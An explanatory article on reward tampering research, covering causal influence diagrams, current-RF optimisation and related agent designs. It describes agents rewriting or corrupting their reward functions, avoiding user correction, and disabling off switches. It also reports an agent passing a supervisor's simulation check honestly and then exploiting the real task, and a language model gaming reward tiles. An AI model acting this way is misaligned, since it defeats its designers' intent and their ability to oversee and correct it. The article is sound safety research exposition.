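# Reward tampering and causal incentive research at DeepMind, 2019 to 2021

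## What reward tampering is and how the researchers modelled it

Reward tampering occurs when a reinforcement learning agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number it receives at each step. Designers choose the reward so that the agent earns a high total by doing a task well. But the agent may be able to influence the program that computes the reward, the people who correct that program, or the sensors that supply it with information. The agent may then earn a high total without doing the task. Between 2019 and 2021, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind studied when an agent has an incentive to interfere with this process and which agent designs remove that incentive. *Reward Tampering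 Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account.

### Observed and intended reward

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step t, the world is in a state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Each state yields a reward R_t. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and a standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode of fixed length.

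What counts as the state depends on where the agent works. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it may be the positions of the dirt and furniture. For an agent that deals with the wider world, Everitt and colleagues suggest treating the state as that of the entire physical universe. The computer that calculates the reward is then part of the environment, and the agent's actions may affect it.

Textbooks assume that the designer can assign rewards to states so that maximising the reward received means completing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would reflect the task its designers want done. The implemented reward function (RF) is the program or learned model that turns information about the world into the observed reward, which the agent maximises.

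The researchers write the reward as R(S; Θ), where the formula R stays fixed and the parameter Θ selects a particular reward function. At step t, the agent observes the reward R(S_t; Θ_t), where Θ_t is the parameter of the implemented function. The intended reward is R(S_t; Θ∗), where Θ∗ is the parameter of the function the designers intended. The agent maximises the sum of the observed rewards, which serves the designers only as long as Θ_t stays close enough to Θ∗.

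The model covers online learning, in which the agent learns and acts in the same environment that contains its reward process. Everitt and colleagues expect many of the results to carry over in some form to agents that train in one environment and act in another, but they don't work out the details.

### Gaming and tampering

In reward gaming, an agent collects unintended reward by exploiting a reward function that specifies the task poorly, without tampering with the reward process. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), about an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong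 way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributed the failure to reward shaping, in which an agent gets some reward on the way to the goal, because the extra reward changed which behaviour was optimal.

Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. A hypothetical agent that found such a sequence could in principle set its own score. That would be reward tampering, because the agent would have altered the process that computes the score. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, an August 2019 Medium post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, treats gaming and tampering as two types of reward hacking, the wider name for finding loopholes in a reward.

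In one form of tampering, called reward function (RF) tampering, an agent inappropriately changes its implemented reward function. An agent may also change the function in ways its designers welcome, for instance by asking the user for a correction. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two using "intended-RF conditions", the stated or unstated assumptions under which the user hopes the implemented reward function will eventually match the intended one. Typically, these include that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not tamper with the feedback that trains the function. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. Because this definition depends on what the designers assumed, two teams could in principle disagree about whether the same agent had tampered.

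In the direct form of reward function (RF) tampering, an agent rewrites the reward program or overwrites its output. Many researchers call this wireheading. Olds and Milner's 1954 experiments are a biological parallel. They implanted electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that delivered the current and forgot to eat and sleep.

The indirect form is feedback tampering, which works through the user's feedback or updates. It matters because good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so designers often train them on human judgements. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, works out how to write one itself, and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum reward.

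RF-input tampering leaves the reward function unchanged but corrupts the information it receives about the world. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. The input also changes for innocent reasons, such as the agent turning its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that an agent tampers with the input when it pushes the relationship between the observations and the task-relevant features of the world beyond its intended range of variation. They specify task-relevant features to cover cases such as an agent holding a photograph in front of the camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but it no longer gives the intended information about the things the task is about.

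RF-input tampering is harder to separate from gaming than the boat and the Mario bug suggest. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering at the start of their paper, but later describe RF-input tampering as a specific type of gaming. In both, an unaltered reward function rewards the wrong thing. The boat's score counted real targets, though, whereas the car's reward would be based on a false position.

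Language models now run into related problems in small test worlds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine simple environments from 2017, into text and ran four models in them for 100 episodes each. In Boat Race, a miniature of the CoastRunners problem, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single reward tile, even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. This exploit averaged 9.43 points of observed reward, less than the 24.07 averaged by Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove proper laps.

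Tomato Watering is closer to RF-input tampering. The agent's reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered, and one tile makes all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward but only 3.41 in true performance. Çağatan and Zhao interpret this gap as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. However, a thorough exploit would have earned about 55, and the prompts described neither the goal nor the reward. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that the models received a corrupted reward than that they pursued it. None of the nine environments lets an agent rewrite its reward function, so the experiment does not test RF tampering.

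### The causal influence diagram

To find the routes by which an agent can obtain reward, Everitt and colleagues draw the agent and its environment as a causal influence diagram (CID). This is a graph of causes and effects with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for what it maximises. Every node stands for a random variable, and the arrows never run in a circle. The notation is short:

- A square node is a decision, which the agent makes.
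- A diamond node is a utility. Its value is a real number, and the agent maximises the expected sum of all the diamonds.
- A round node is a chance node, and covers everything else, such as the state of the world.
- A solid arrow leads into a round or diamond node and stands for causal influence.
- A dotted arrow leads into a square node. It is an information link, and marks something the agent knows when it decides.

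The graph gives only the structure of a decision problem. To specify a particular problem, the modeller adds a probability distribution for each round and diamond node, conditional on the nodes with arrows into it. The agent supplies the distributions for the square nodes, which make up its policy. Each decision can depend only on the variables with dotted arrows into it, so leaving out an arrow is also a modelling assumption. For example, to model an agent that does not know its reward function, the modeller leaves out the arrows from the reward parameter to the decisions.

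An arrow in the diagram means that one variable can affect another, though it may have no effect. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal (something worth bringing about because it leads to reward), but it cannot establish one by itself.

The diagram for RF tampering covers three time steps. Real episodes are far longer, but three steps are enough to show one action altering the circumstances of the next. The diagram starts from an ordinary MDP, with the states S₁, S₂ and S₃ as round nodes, the actions A₁ and A₂ as squares, and the rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃ as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues add a round node for the implemented reward parameter at each step, Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃, and one for the intended parameter, Θ∗. They call the result an MDP with a modifiable implemented reward function.

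The state and the reward parameter at each step now cause that step's reward. The previous parameter, the intended parameter Θ∗, the previous state and the previous action cause each new reward parameter. Θ∗ has an arrow to the new parameter because users correct the reward function with the intended one in mind.

The action A₁ can affect reward through several paths in the diagram. On the wanted path, A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the agent changes the world, say by bringing an object to the right place, and the reward function registers the change. This path may continue through S₃ to R₃ if the object stays there. On the unwanted path, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, the agent changes how the reward function scores the world's task-relevant features while leaving the features themselves alone. Because Θ₂ feeds into Θ₃, a single act of tampering can also increase reward at later steps. On a mixed path, A₁ → S₂ → Θ₃ → R₃,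 the agent first arranges the world, and that arrangement then affects the reward function. A standard agent adds up R₂ and R₃ regardless of which path produced them.

The arrow from A₁ to Θ₂ represents both welcome and unwelcome influence, so the graph does not distinguish a requested correction from a hack. That distinction comes from the intended-RF conditions. The graph does identify a path for designers to target, and the agent designs that Everitt and colleagues compare are ways of removing the unwanted path from what the agent optimises.

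### Rocks and diamonds

The running example is a small gridworld, a board of square cells where the agent moves one cell at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks there.

In the 2021 version of the tampering problem there are one diamond and two rocks, and the reward function is itself a part of the board. The implemented reward is

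R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area).

Each of the two parameters is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile, which flips the parameter's sign when the agent steps on it. The intended setting is +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. Another tile represents the user, who corrects the parameters if the agent goes there.

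Under the intended setting, the agent can earn at most one point per step, from the single diamond. If Θ_rock is +1, each of the two rocks earns one point per step while it is in the goal area. An agent that maximises observed reward therefore has an incentive to avoid the user and to flip the signs itself until everything it can push earns positive reward.

The example is more demanding because the reward function starts out wrong. If it had been right from the beginning, an agent could do well by leaving it alone, or even by defending it against every change. On this board, an agent that defends the function gathers rocks. The designers need an agent that neither rewrites the function nor interferes with its correction.

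An earlier layout, in the Medium post by Everitt and colleagues, borrowed its mechanism from Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which words on the board state the rules and the player changes the rules by pushing the words. The reward description correctly names diamonds at first, but there are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent gets the most reward by first pushing the reward word to make rocks count and then collecting rocks. Because tampering is the only thing that can go wrong with the reward function in this layout, it demonstrates tampering clearly but is of little use for studying agents that need correcting.

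Another variant illustrates RF-input tampering. The agent sees only four cells, up and to the right of itself, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to one of the observed cells. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to small pictures taped to the camera lens, because they move with the agent. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. The agent earns the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. This makes it harder to navigate, because the agent relies on the same camera to find its way. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could corrupt that one without losing its own sight, so it would have more reason to tamper.

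### The versions of the paper

The work grew out of Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis and a June 2018 technical report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. In the report, Everitt and Hutter (2018) used causal graphs without special nodes for decisions and utilities to classify the ways a reinforcement learner's goals can differ from its designers'. The first preprint on reward tampering followed in August 2019. According to a note on the 2018 report, this preprint replaced it and had only Everitt and Hutter as authors. Krakovna had commented on drafts of the report, and Kumar co-wrote the Medium post, also from August 2019. The early 2021 revision lists Everitt, Hutter, Krakovna and Kumar as authors. Some terms changed between versions. "Simulation optimisation" in 2018 became "current-RF optimisation", meaning planning that scores all predicted future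 states with the current reward function. *Synthese* published the reward tampering paper in November 2021, in volume 198.

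## How an agent's incentives are read from a causal diagram

In the tampering diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through its reward function to its reward. To interpret such paths, the researchers needed a theory of what a causal graph implies about an agent's incentives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines four concepts and proves a graphical test for each. Value of information concerns variables the agent would benefit from observing, and response incentives concern variables it has reason to react to. Value of control and instrumental control incentives both concern variables it would benefit from influencing.

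The 2021 paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI and combined two preprints. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defined two kinds of incentive. An agent has an observation incentive on a variable it would gain from observing, and an intervention incentive on a variable it would gain from setting at will. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argued that these concepts overstate the incentives behind an agent's behaviour. In chess, for instance, a program would gain if it could make its opponent resign at once, so it has an intervention incentive on resignation even when none of its moves could bring that about. The preprint therefore introduced narrower concepts, limited to what the agent can respond to and control. The 2021 paper keeps both sets of concepts, but calls the broad ones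 by their older names, value of information and value of control.

### From a graph to a model

A causal influence diagram shows which variables can affect which. To define incentives, Everitt and colleagues also need to compare what happens with what would have happened in the same circumstances. They do this with a structural causal influence model, which adds three things to the diagram:

- a random input for each variable, standing for whatever the diagram leaves out;
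- a probability distribution over these inputs, which are independent of one another;
- a function for each variable except the decision, which computes its value from its random input and its parents (the nodes with arrows into it).

The agent's policy supplies the missing function for the decision, so the values of the random inputs determine every other value. A modeller can then keep the same inputs, set one variable to a different value and calculate what else would have changed.

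Many models share the same graph, and a graph *admits* an incentive if at least one of those models has it. A graphical test is sound if it never rules out an incentive that the graph admits. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that the graph does not admit, so ruling out any more would require information beyond the graph. Everitt and colleagues proved that all four of their tests are sound and complete for graphs with a single decision.

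### Grade prediction: what the agent needs to know

In the first example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. It wants accurate predictions but does not want the model to treat applicants differently because of race or gender. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender does not affect grades in this hypothetical cohort. The model takes each applicant's high school and gender as inputs. Its decision is the predicted grade, and its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades.

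A variable has *value of information* if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. To test for this, the modeller draws an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already, and checks whether the variable could provide information about a utility that the decision affects, beyond what the decision and the agent's other observations provide. The test does not apply to variables that the decision affects, because the added arrow would create a cycle.

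The check uses a standard rule called d-separation. Information can travel along a path with or against the arrows. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks the path. Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless B, or something B affects, is known. If every path between the variable and the utility is blocked, the variable has no value of information.

The high school passes this test because it carries information about the student's education, and therefore about the grade. Gender fails the test. Race also fails, because its only path to the grade runs through the high school, which is already an input to the model.

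A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change to the variable would change the decision with the random inputs held fixed. To test for this graphically, the modeller first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the information test, which gives the minimal reduction of the graph. The original graph admits a response incentive on a variable if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from that variable to the decision.

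The minimal reduction removes gender's arrow but keeps the path race → high school → predicted grade. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the model and adding it would not improve its predictions. Everitt and colleagues link this to counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same if a sensitive attribute such as race were different. They prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair.

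The university could remove the incentive by withholding the high school from the model. Race would then gain value of information, because no other input would provide the information race carries about the grade. If another input correlated with race, the model could use it to make better predictions. Designers may want some response incentives, such as one on an agent's shutdown button.

### Content recommendation: what the agent would influence

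In the second example, an algorithm chooses posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the algorithm to use polarising content to make the user more predictable. The algorithm sees a model of the user's original opinions. The posts can change those opinions, and the influenced opinions affect the clicks.

A variable X has positive *value of control* if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by choosing the function that sets X as well as its own policy:

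max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U_g]

Here π is a policy, U is total utility, and U_g is the utility when g replaces the usual function for X. A graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node.

Every variable in the recommendation diagram except the decision passes this test, including the user's original opinions, which the algorithm cannot alter because they come before its decision. As in the chess example, value of control is therefore a poor guide to what the algorithm will try to do.

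An *instrumental control incentive* also takes account of what the agent can influence. It is present on X, when the agent has observed o, if for every optimal policy π∗ there is an alternative decision d such that

E_π∗[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π∗[U | o].

The right-hand side is the expected utility under the optimal policy. On the left, X_d is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d, and U_{X_d} is the utility if X took that value while the agent still made its usual decision. U_{X_d} is a nested counterfactual because it uses the result of one hypothetical (what X would have been) to define another (what the utility would then be). It isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through X.

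Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user starts out calm and has a 0.3 chance of clicking on either a neutral or a polarising post. A neutral post leaves the user calm, but a polarising post changes the user's opinion, which raises the chance of a click on later polarising posts to 0.5.

| Post shown | User's opinion when clicking | Chance of a click | Chance predicted from original opinion |
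|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Calm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Polarising | Changed | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Polarising | Calm, as after a neutral post | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An algorithm that maximises clicks shows the polarising post and has an expected utility of 0.5. In the nested counterfactual (last row), the algorithm still shows the polarising post, but the user's opinion is what it would have been after the neutral post, and the expected utility falls to 0.3. Because the two utilities differ, the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

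The theorem gives a graphical test that is simpler than the definition. A graph with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to a utility node. The "only if" direction has a short proof. If no path leads from D to X, changing the decision doesn't change X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't change the utility. In either case, the two quantities compared in the definition are equal, so there is no incentive.

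The other half requires building only one model that has the incentive. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that extends the AAAI paper, builds one in which the decision is 0 or 1 and each variable along the path copies it. The best decision is 1, which yields a utility of 1. Resetting X to the value it would have had under a decision of 0 lowers the utility to 0.

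Everitt and colleagues propose to remove the incentive by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The influenced opinions then have no path to the utility. In the invented example, both posts score 0.3 regardless of how the user's opinion changes. The algorithm still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it has reason to show posts that suit the user. However, the predictions must be about the original user. If the training data include users whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, the effect of manipulation may re-enter the reward.

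The redesigned algorithm can still change the user. With both posts at 0.3, it has no reason to avoid the polarising one. If a calm user were slightly more likely to click on the polarising post, the algorithm would choose it and change the user's opinion as a side effect. Carey introduces a separate concept, the impact incentive, for an optimal agent's influence on a variable, whether or not that influence helps it gain utility.

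### The test applied to reward tampering

In the tampering diagram, the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ runs from a decision through the reward parameter to a utility node, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the implemented reward function. It also admits one on the state S₂, through A₁ → S₂ → R₂, and this incentive makes the agent do its task.

Designers can cut the unwanted path before Θ₂, by preventing the action from affecting the reward function, or after it, by preventing the changed function from affecting what the agent maximises. The recommendation example and current-RF optimisation both use the second method.

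The theorem covers only one decision, but the tampering diagram has two, A₁ and A₂. Everitt and colleagues note that a modeller can treat choosing a whole policy as a single decision, or fix the policy for later decisions in advance. A planned second part of the 2019 preprint was to cover several decisions and agents.

With several decisions, an incentive at one step can depend on what the agent does at another. Carey gives the example of a two-digit combination lock that opens at 9-9. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because then no second digit will open the lock. Carey proves that the single-decision test can still rule incentives out. The modeller turns every decision except one into a chance node and looks for a path. If there is none, the remaining decision has no such incentive, whatever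 the agent does at the other steps. Removing every path from A₁ through Θ₂ to reward therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on Θ₂ at A₁, even though the original theorem did not cover designs with several decisions.

### Limits of the method

A diagram without the relevant path rules out the incentive, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. If the polarising post had a 0.3 chance of a click whatever the user's opinion, for example, the same diagram would still allow the incentive, but it would be absent from this model. According to Carey, nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it.

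The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. A post that raised the chance of a click from 0.3 to 0.301 would produce the same diagram as one that raised it to 0.5. The difference is hard to measure even with plenty of data, because the nested counterfactual combines the effect of one post with the opinion that would have followed another. The same user can't experience both histories at once, so the estimate depends on further assumptions.

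The modeller must also know the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues consider this less of a problem for designers, who choose the agent's objective and often know what influences it. They add that causal relationships that change over time are difficult to represent in the diagrams.

The result can depend on what the modeller counts as the agent, even when the facts about the system are settled. Carey discusses Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole program and its utility is the reward, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, the next state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears. The program is physically the same in both cases, and its influence on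 the world may be just as finely tuned to reward. For reward tampering, a diagram without the unwanted path is therefore reassuring only if it represents what training optimises.

### Software and later work

James Fox and colleagues released PyCID, an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams, in 2021. The research group summarised its work that June in the post *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposed causal games, which can represent several agents and decisions, as a basis for a more general theory of incentives.

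Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied the instrumental control incentive in *MONA* to each action of an agent trained only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. They proved that this agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does. The MONA agent can still have an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval of its current action. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise a different problem, getting an AI system to report what it knows.

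## Current-RF optimisation and the other designs that remove the incentive

Designers could try to prevent tampering by isolating or encrypting the reward function. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way round most of them. They propose changing what the agent maximises, so that it gains nothing by tampering even when it is able to tamper. Current-RF optimisation removes the incentive to tamper with the reward function in this way.

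### The change of objective

Suppose an agent is choosing an action at step k of an episode that ends at step m. A standard agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

sum over t = k, …, m of R(S_t; Θ_t).

The function in place at each future step scores the state at that step, so a plan can raise the total by changing the function. A current-RF agent maximises

sum over t = k, …, m of R(S_t; Θ_k).

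Current-RF optimisation changes only the subscript on Θ. The agent still predicts future states, but it scores them all with its current reward function, so a function it installs later adds nothing to the total. A different Θ_k might give a higher score, but the agent cannot change Θ_k because it is set before the agent acts. At step k + 1, the agent plans again with whatever reward function is then in place.

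To do this, the agent must calculate rewards for states it has only predicted. It therefore needs query access to the reward function, meaning it can find out what the function would return for any state without going there. Everitt and colleagues think designers can often provide this access, since the reward function is usually a computer program. The function must accept the agent's representation of the world as input, which designers can arrange by training the function on that representation. In the rocks and diamonds gridworld, designers can give the agent the reward formula and tell it which tiles hold the parameters.

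Many planning agents instead learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received. This doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, although it looks similar to current-RF optimisation. After such an agent has stepped on the parameter tiles a few times by accident, a good reward predictor will predict high reward for some kinds of tampering, and the agent will plan to tamper in those ways.

Everitt and colleagues trace current-RF optimisation to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, theoretical agents that can rewrite any part of their source code, including their reward function. Schmidhuber proposed that these agents evaluate simulated futures with their current reward function. A designer might prefer an agent that always uses its initial function, but that agent would have to rely on its memory of the function, which could also change, so much the same analysis applies.

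### Considering or ignoring a change of goal

A current-RF agent may undo its own earlier work. If its reward function rewards rocks at first and only diamonds later, it may push rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency (TI), and designers must choose whether the agent takes it into account.

A TI-considering agent foresees that a new reward function would make it act differently, and it scores the consequences with the old function. To plan, it starts with the last action of the episode and works out what it would do for every possible combination of state and reward function. It then moves back one action at a time, taking its later choices as given, until it reaches the present. In the causal diagram, this gives the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where Θ₁ now determines the reward R₃ for state S₃.

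The agent therefore has an incentive to preserve its reward function. This is useful against accidents and attackers, but the agent has the same reason to resist correction by its designers. If it is currently rewarded for collecting rocks, a correction would lead it to collect fewer, which is a worse outcome by its current reward function.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will maximise its current reward function for the rest of the episode, even if that function changes. It finds the best policy on that assumption, takes the first action and plans again at the next step. In the diagram of its planning problem, the imagined future agent does not need Θ₂ to choose A₂, so the modeller can delete the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂. This leaves no path from Θ₂ to reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on its reward function.

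This works because the agent wrongly assumes that its later actions will follow its current reward function. If the function changes, those actions follow the new one. Everitt and colleagues therefore draw one diagram of the model the agent uses to plan and another of what actually happens. They also warn that designers may need to take care that a TI-ignoring agent doesn't accidentally learn the more accurate model.

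Indifference to correction has its own dangers. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for every diamond produced and can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent may know that its user wants only a million diamonds and will later try to change the reward function, but it will start the process anyway because its present function favours more diamonds. Correcting the agent afterwards won't stop the process. Indifference also means that a TI-ignoring agent won't repair a broken channel through which its user sends corrections, unless its present reward function gives it a reason to.

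### Three assumptions

The argument for TI-ignoring agents assumes that the implemented reward function is private, uninformative and state-based.

A private reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other parties can read the function, it also affects the world through their responses. For example, an agent negotiating a contract might get better terms by installing a reward function that commits it to keeping its side of the bargain. The better terms score higher even under the old function, so the agent has a reason to make the change.

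An uninformative reward function gives the agent no useful information about the world that it doesn't already have. Suppose that only the user knows which of two boxes contains a diamond, and that the user's next update to the function depends on the answer. The agent could use the update as a clue. The arrow from Θ₂ to A₂ would then matter to its planning, and the agent would have a reason to make the update more informative.

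A state-based reward function depends on the state of the world and not on the reward parameters. If the current reward function assigned reward for having a particular future reward function, the agent would have a direct reason to install that function.

### What the agents do in the gridworld

The table below applies the paper's reward formula to the 2021 gridworld, which has one diamond, two rocks, a tile for each reward parameter and a tile for the user. It assumes that the initial reward function gives −1 for a diamond and +1 for a rock, and that the goal area has room for all three objects. The figures give the reward per step once the objects are in place, and are calculated from the formula rather than taken from experiments.

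| Agent | Reward function it ends up with | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1 for both | One diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | Initial function | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | Corrected by the user | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard agent flips the diamond parameter. The time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering) agent leaves the parameters alone because its current reward function assigns −1 to diamonds, but it also avoids the user. It scores even lower on the intended reward than the standard agent.

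The TI-ignoring agent does what the designers want only because its route to the rocks happens to cross the user's tile, where its reward function is corrected. It then plans again with the corrected function. If the user stood elsewhere, it would collect both rocks and get the same 2 and −2 as the TI-considering agent. If its shortest route crossed a parameter tile, it would flip that parameter as readily as it accepts the correction. Designers could add a penalty for stepping on those tiles, but Everitt and colleagues leave open whether anyone can specify such penalties reliably in more complex environments.

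### From planning to learning

The agents described so far plan with a model of the world, whereas a model-free agent learns from experience how much reward to expect. In their Medium post, Everitt and colleagues tested a model-free version of current-RF optimisation. They trained one value function to predict the number of rocks in the goal area and another to predict the number of diamonds. The current reward description determined which of the two the agent maximised.

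Everitt and colleagues compared the current-RF agent with a standard reinforcement learner in the earlier gridworld, where the agent can change the rules by pushing a word. The standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more observed reward. The current-RF agent didn't tamper and was much better at collecting diamonds, the task its designers intended. This version relies on knowing in advance which two things the reward might count. They expected that most model-based algorithms would be fairly easy to convert to current-RF optimisation and that model-free ones would be harder.

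With a model-free agent, the learning rule can determine whether the agent considers or ignores later changes to its behaviour. Q-learning and SARSA, two common rules, estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the next action. For that next action, Q-learning uses the best one available, while SARSA uses the one actually taken. If a supervisor sometimes overrides the agent, a SARSA agent can therefore learn that being overridden leads to less reward, whereas Q-learning calculates values as if the agent will stay in control. Everitt and colleagues suggested in the 2019 preprint that SARSA may be naturally TI-considering and Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring. They linked this to the distinction between on-policy methods, which learn the value of the policy being followed, and off-policy methods, which can learn about a different one.

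Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied two on-policy versions of SARSA. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action as executed, after any override. Virtual Sarsa learns from an action drawn from the agent's own policy, as if nobody would intervene. Langlois and Everitt proved that Virtual Sarsa, like Q-learning, which is off-policy, converges to the values that would be correct without overrides. Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy therefore does not decide how it responds to overrides. The proof covers agents that store a separate value for every state and action and try every combination infinitely often.

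Langlois and Everitt tested these algorithms in two small gridworlds, along with an evolution strategy, which adjusts the whole policy according to the total reward it earns. In one gridworld, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents show the same trade-off, because an agent that disregards changes to its later actions accepts both supervision and self-damage. The experiments modified the agents' actions rather than their reward functions, so the results apply to reward tampering only by analogy.

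Their third environment was a test of oversight. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and can either complete each task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The honest and exploiting actions earn 0 and 1 in simulation, and 2 and 3 in reality. When the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, at a cost of 3 points. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy from it every time:

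- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit it, and were caught.
- Empirical Sarsa chose the simulated task, where nobody intervenes, and exploited that.
- The evolution strategy behaved honestly in simulation, passed the check, and exploited the real task.

The evolution strategy earned the most, but Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that got caught may be preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

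*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies a related idea to an agent's learning updates. For each new experience, the agent forecasts the policy it would have after learning from the experience and the policy it would have after ignoring it. It scores both with its current estimate of long-term reward and accepts the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score. The method reduced reward hacking in several gridworlds and in modified versions of three simulated robot-control tasks. Like a TI-considering agent, the agent judges changes to itself by its current values. The method therefore depends on those values being roughly right at the start, since a badly mistaken estimate could lead the agent to reject the experiences that would correct the estimate.

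### Learning the intended reward

Current-RF optimisation takes the present reward function as given. Two other designs, which matter most for feedback tampering, have the agent infer a better reward function from its user's feedback without giving it an incentive to distort that feedback.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example. A user wants diamonds, and a truthful expert has told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. Each attempt to collect a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, so two attempts earn 0.5 points on average. Instead, the agent can ask a fool, who always says that the user wants rocks, and then collect a rock, which always succeeds. An agent rewarded according to the latest feedback expects 1 point from this plan, so it prefers to ask the fool.

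In direct learning, the reward at each step is R(S_t; Θ∗), where Θ∗ is the intended reward parameter. The agent never observes Θ∗, so it uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about Θ∗ from the user's feedback. Feedback can change these beliefs but not Θ∗ itself. If the agent knows that the fool says "rocks" whatever Θ∗ is, the answer gives no information about Θ∗, and the plan to ask the fool and collect a rock is worth 0.

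More generally, for every policy π and every candidate parameter θ,

E[P(Θ∗ = θ | states and feedback) | π] = P(Θ∗ = θ).

The left-hand side is the belief the agent expects to hold after following π, and the right-hand side is its belief now. Because they are equal, the agent can't plan to push its beliefs in a chosen direction, which makes its learning uninfluenceable. The agent can still gain by making feedback more informative, so unlike a TI-ignoring agent, it has a reason to keep the user able to give feedback. It also has a reason to avoid irreversible steps while it is uncertain.

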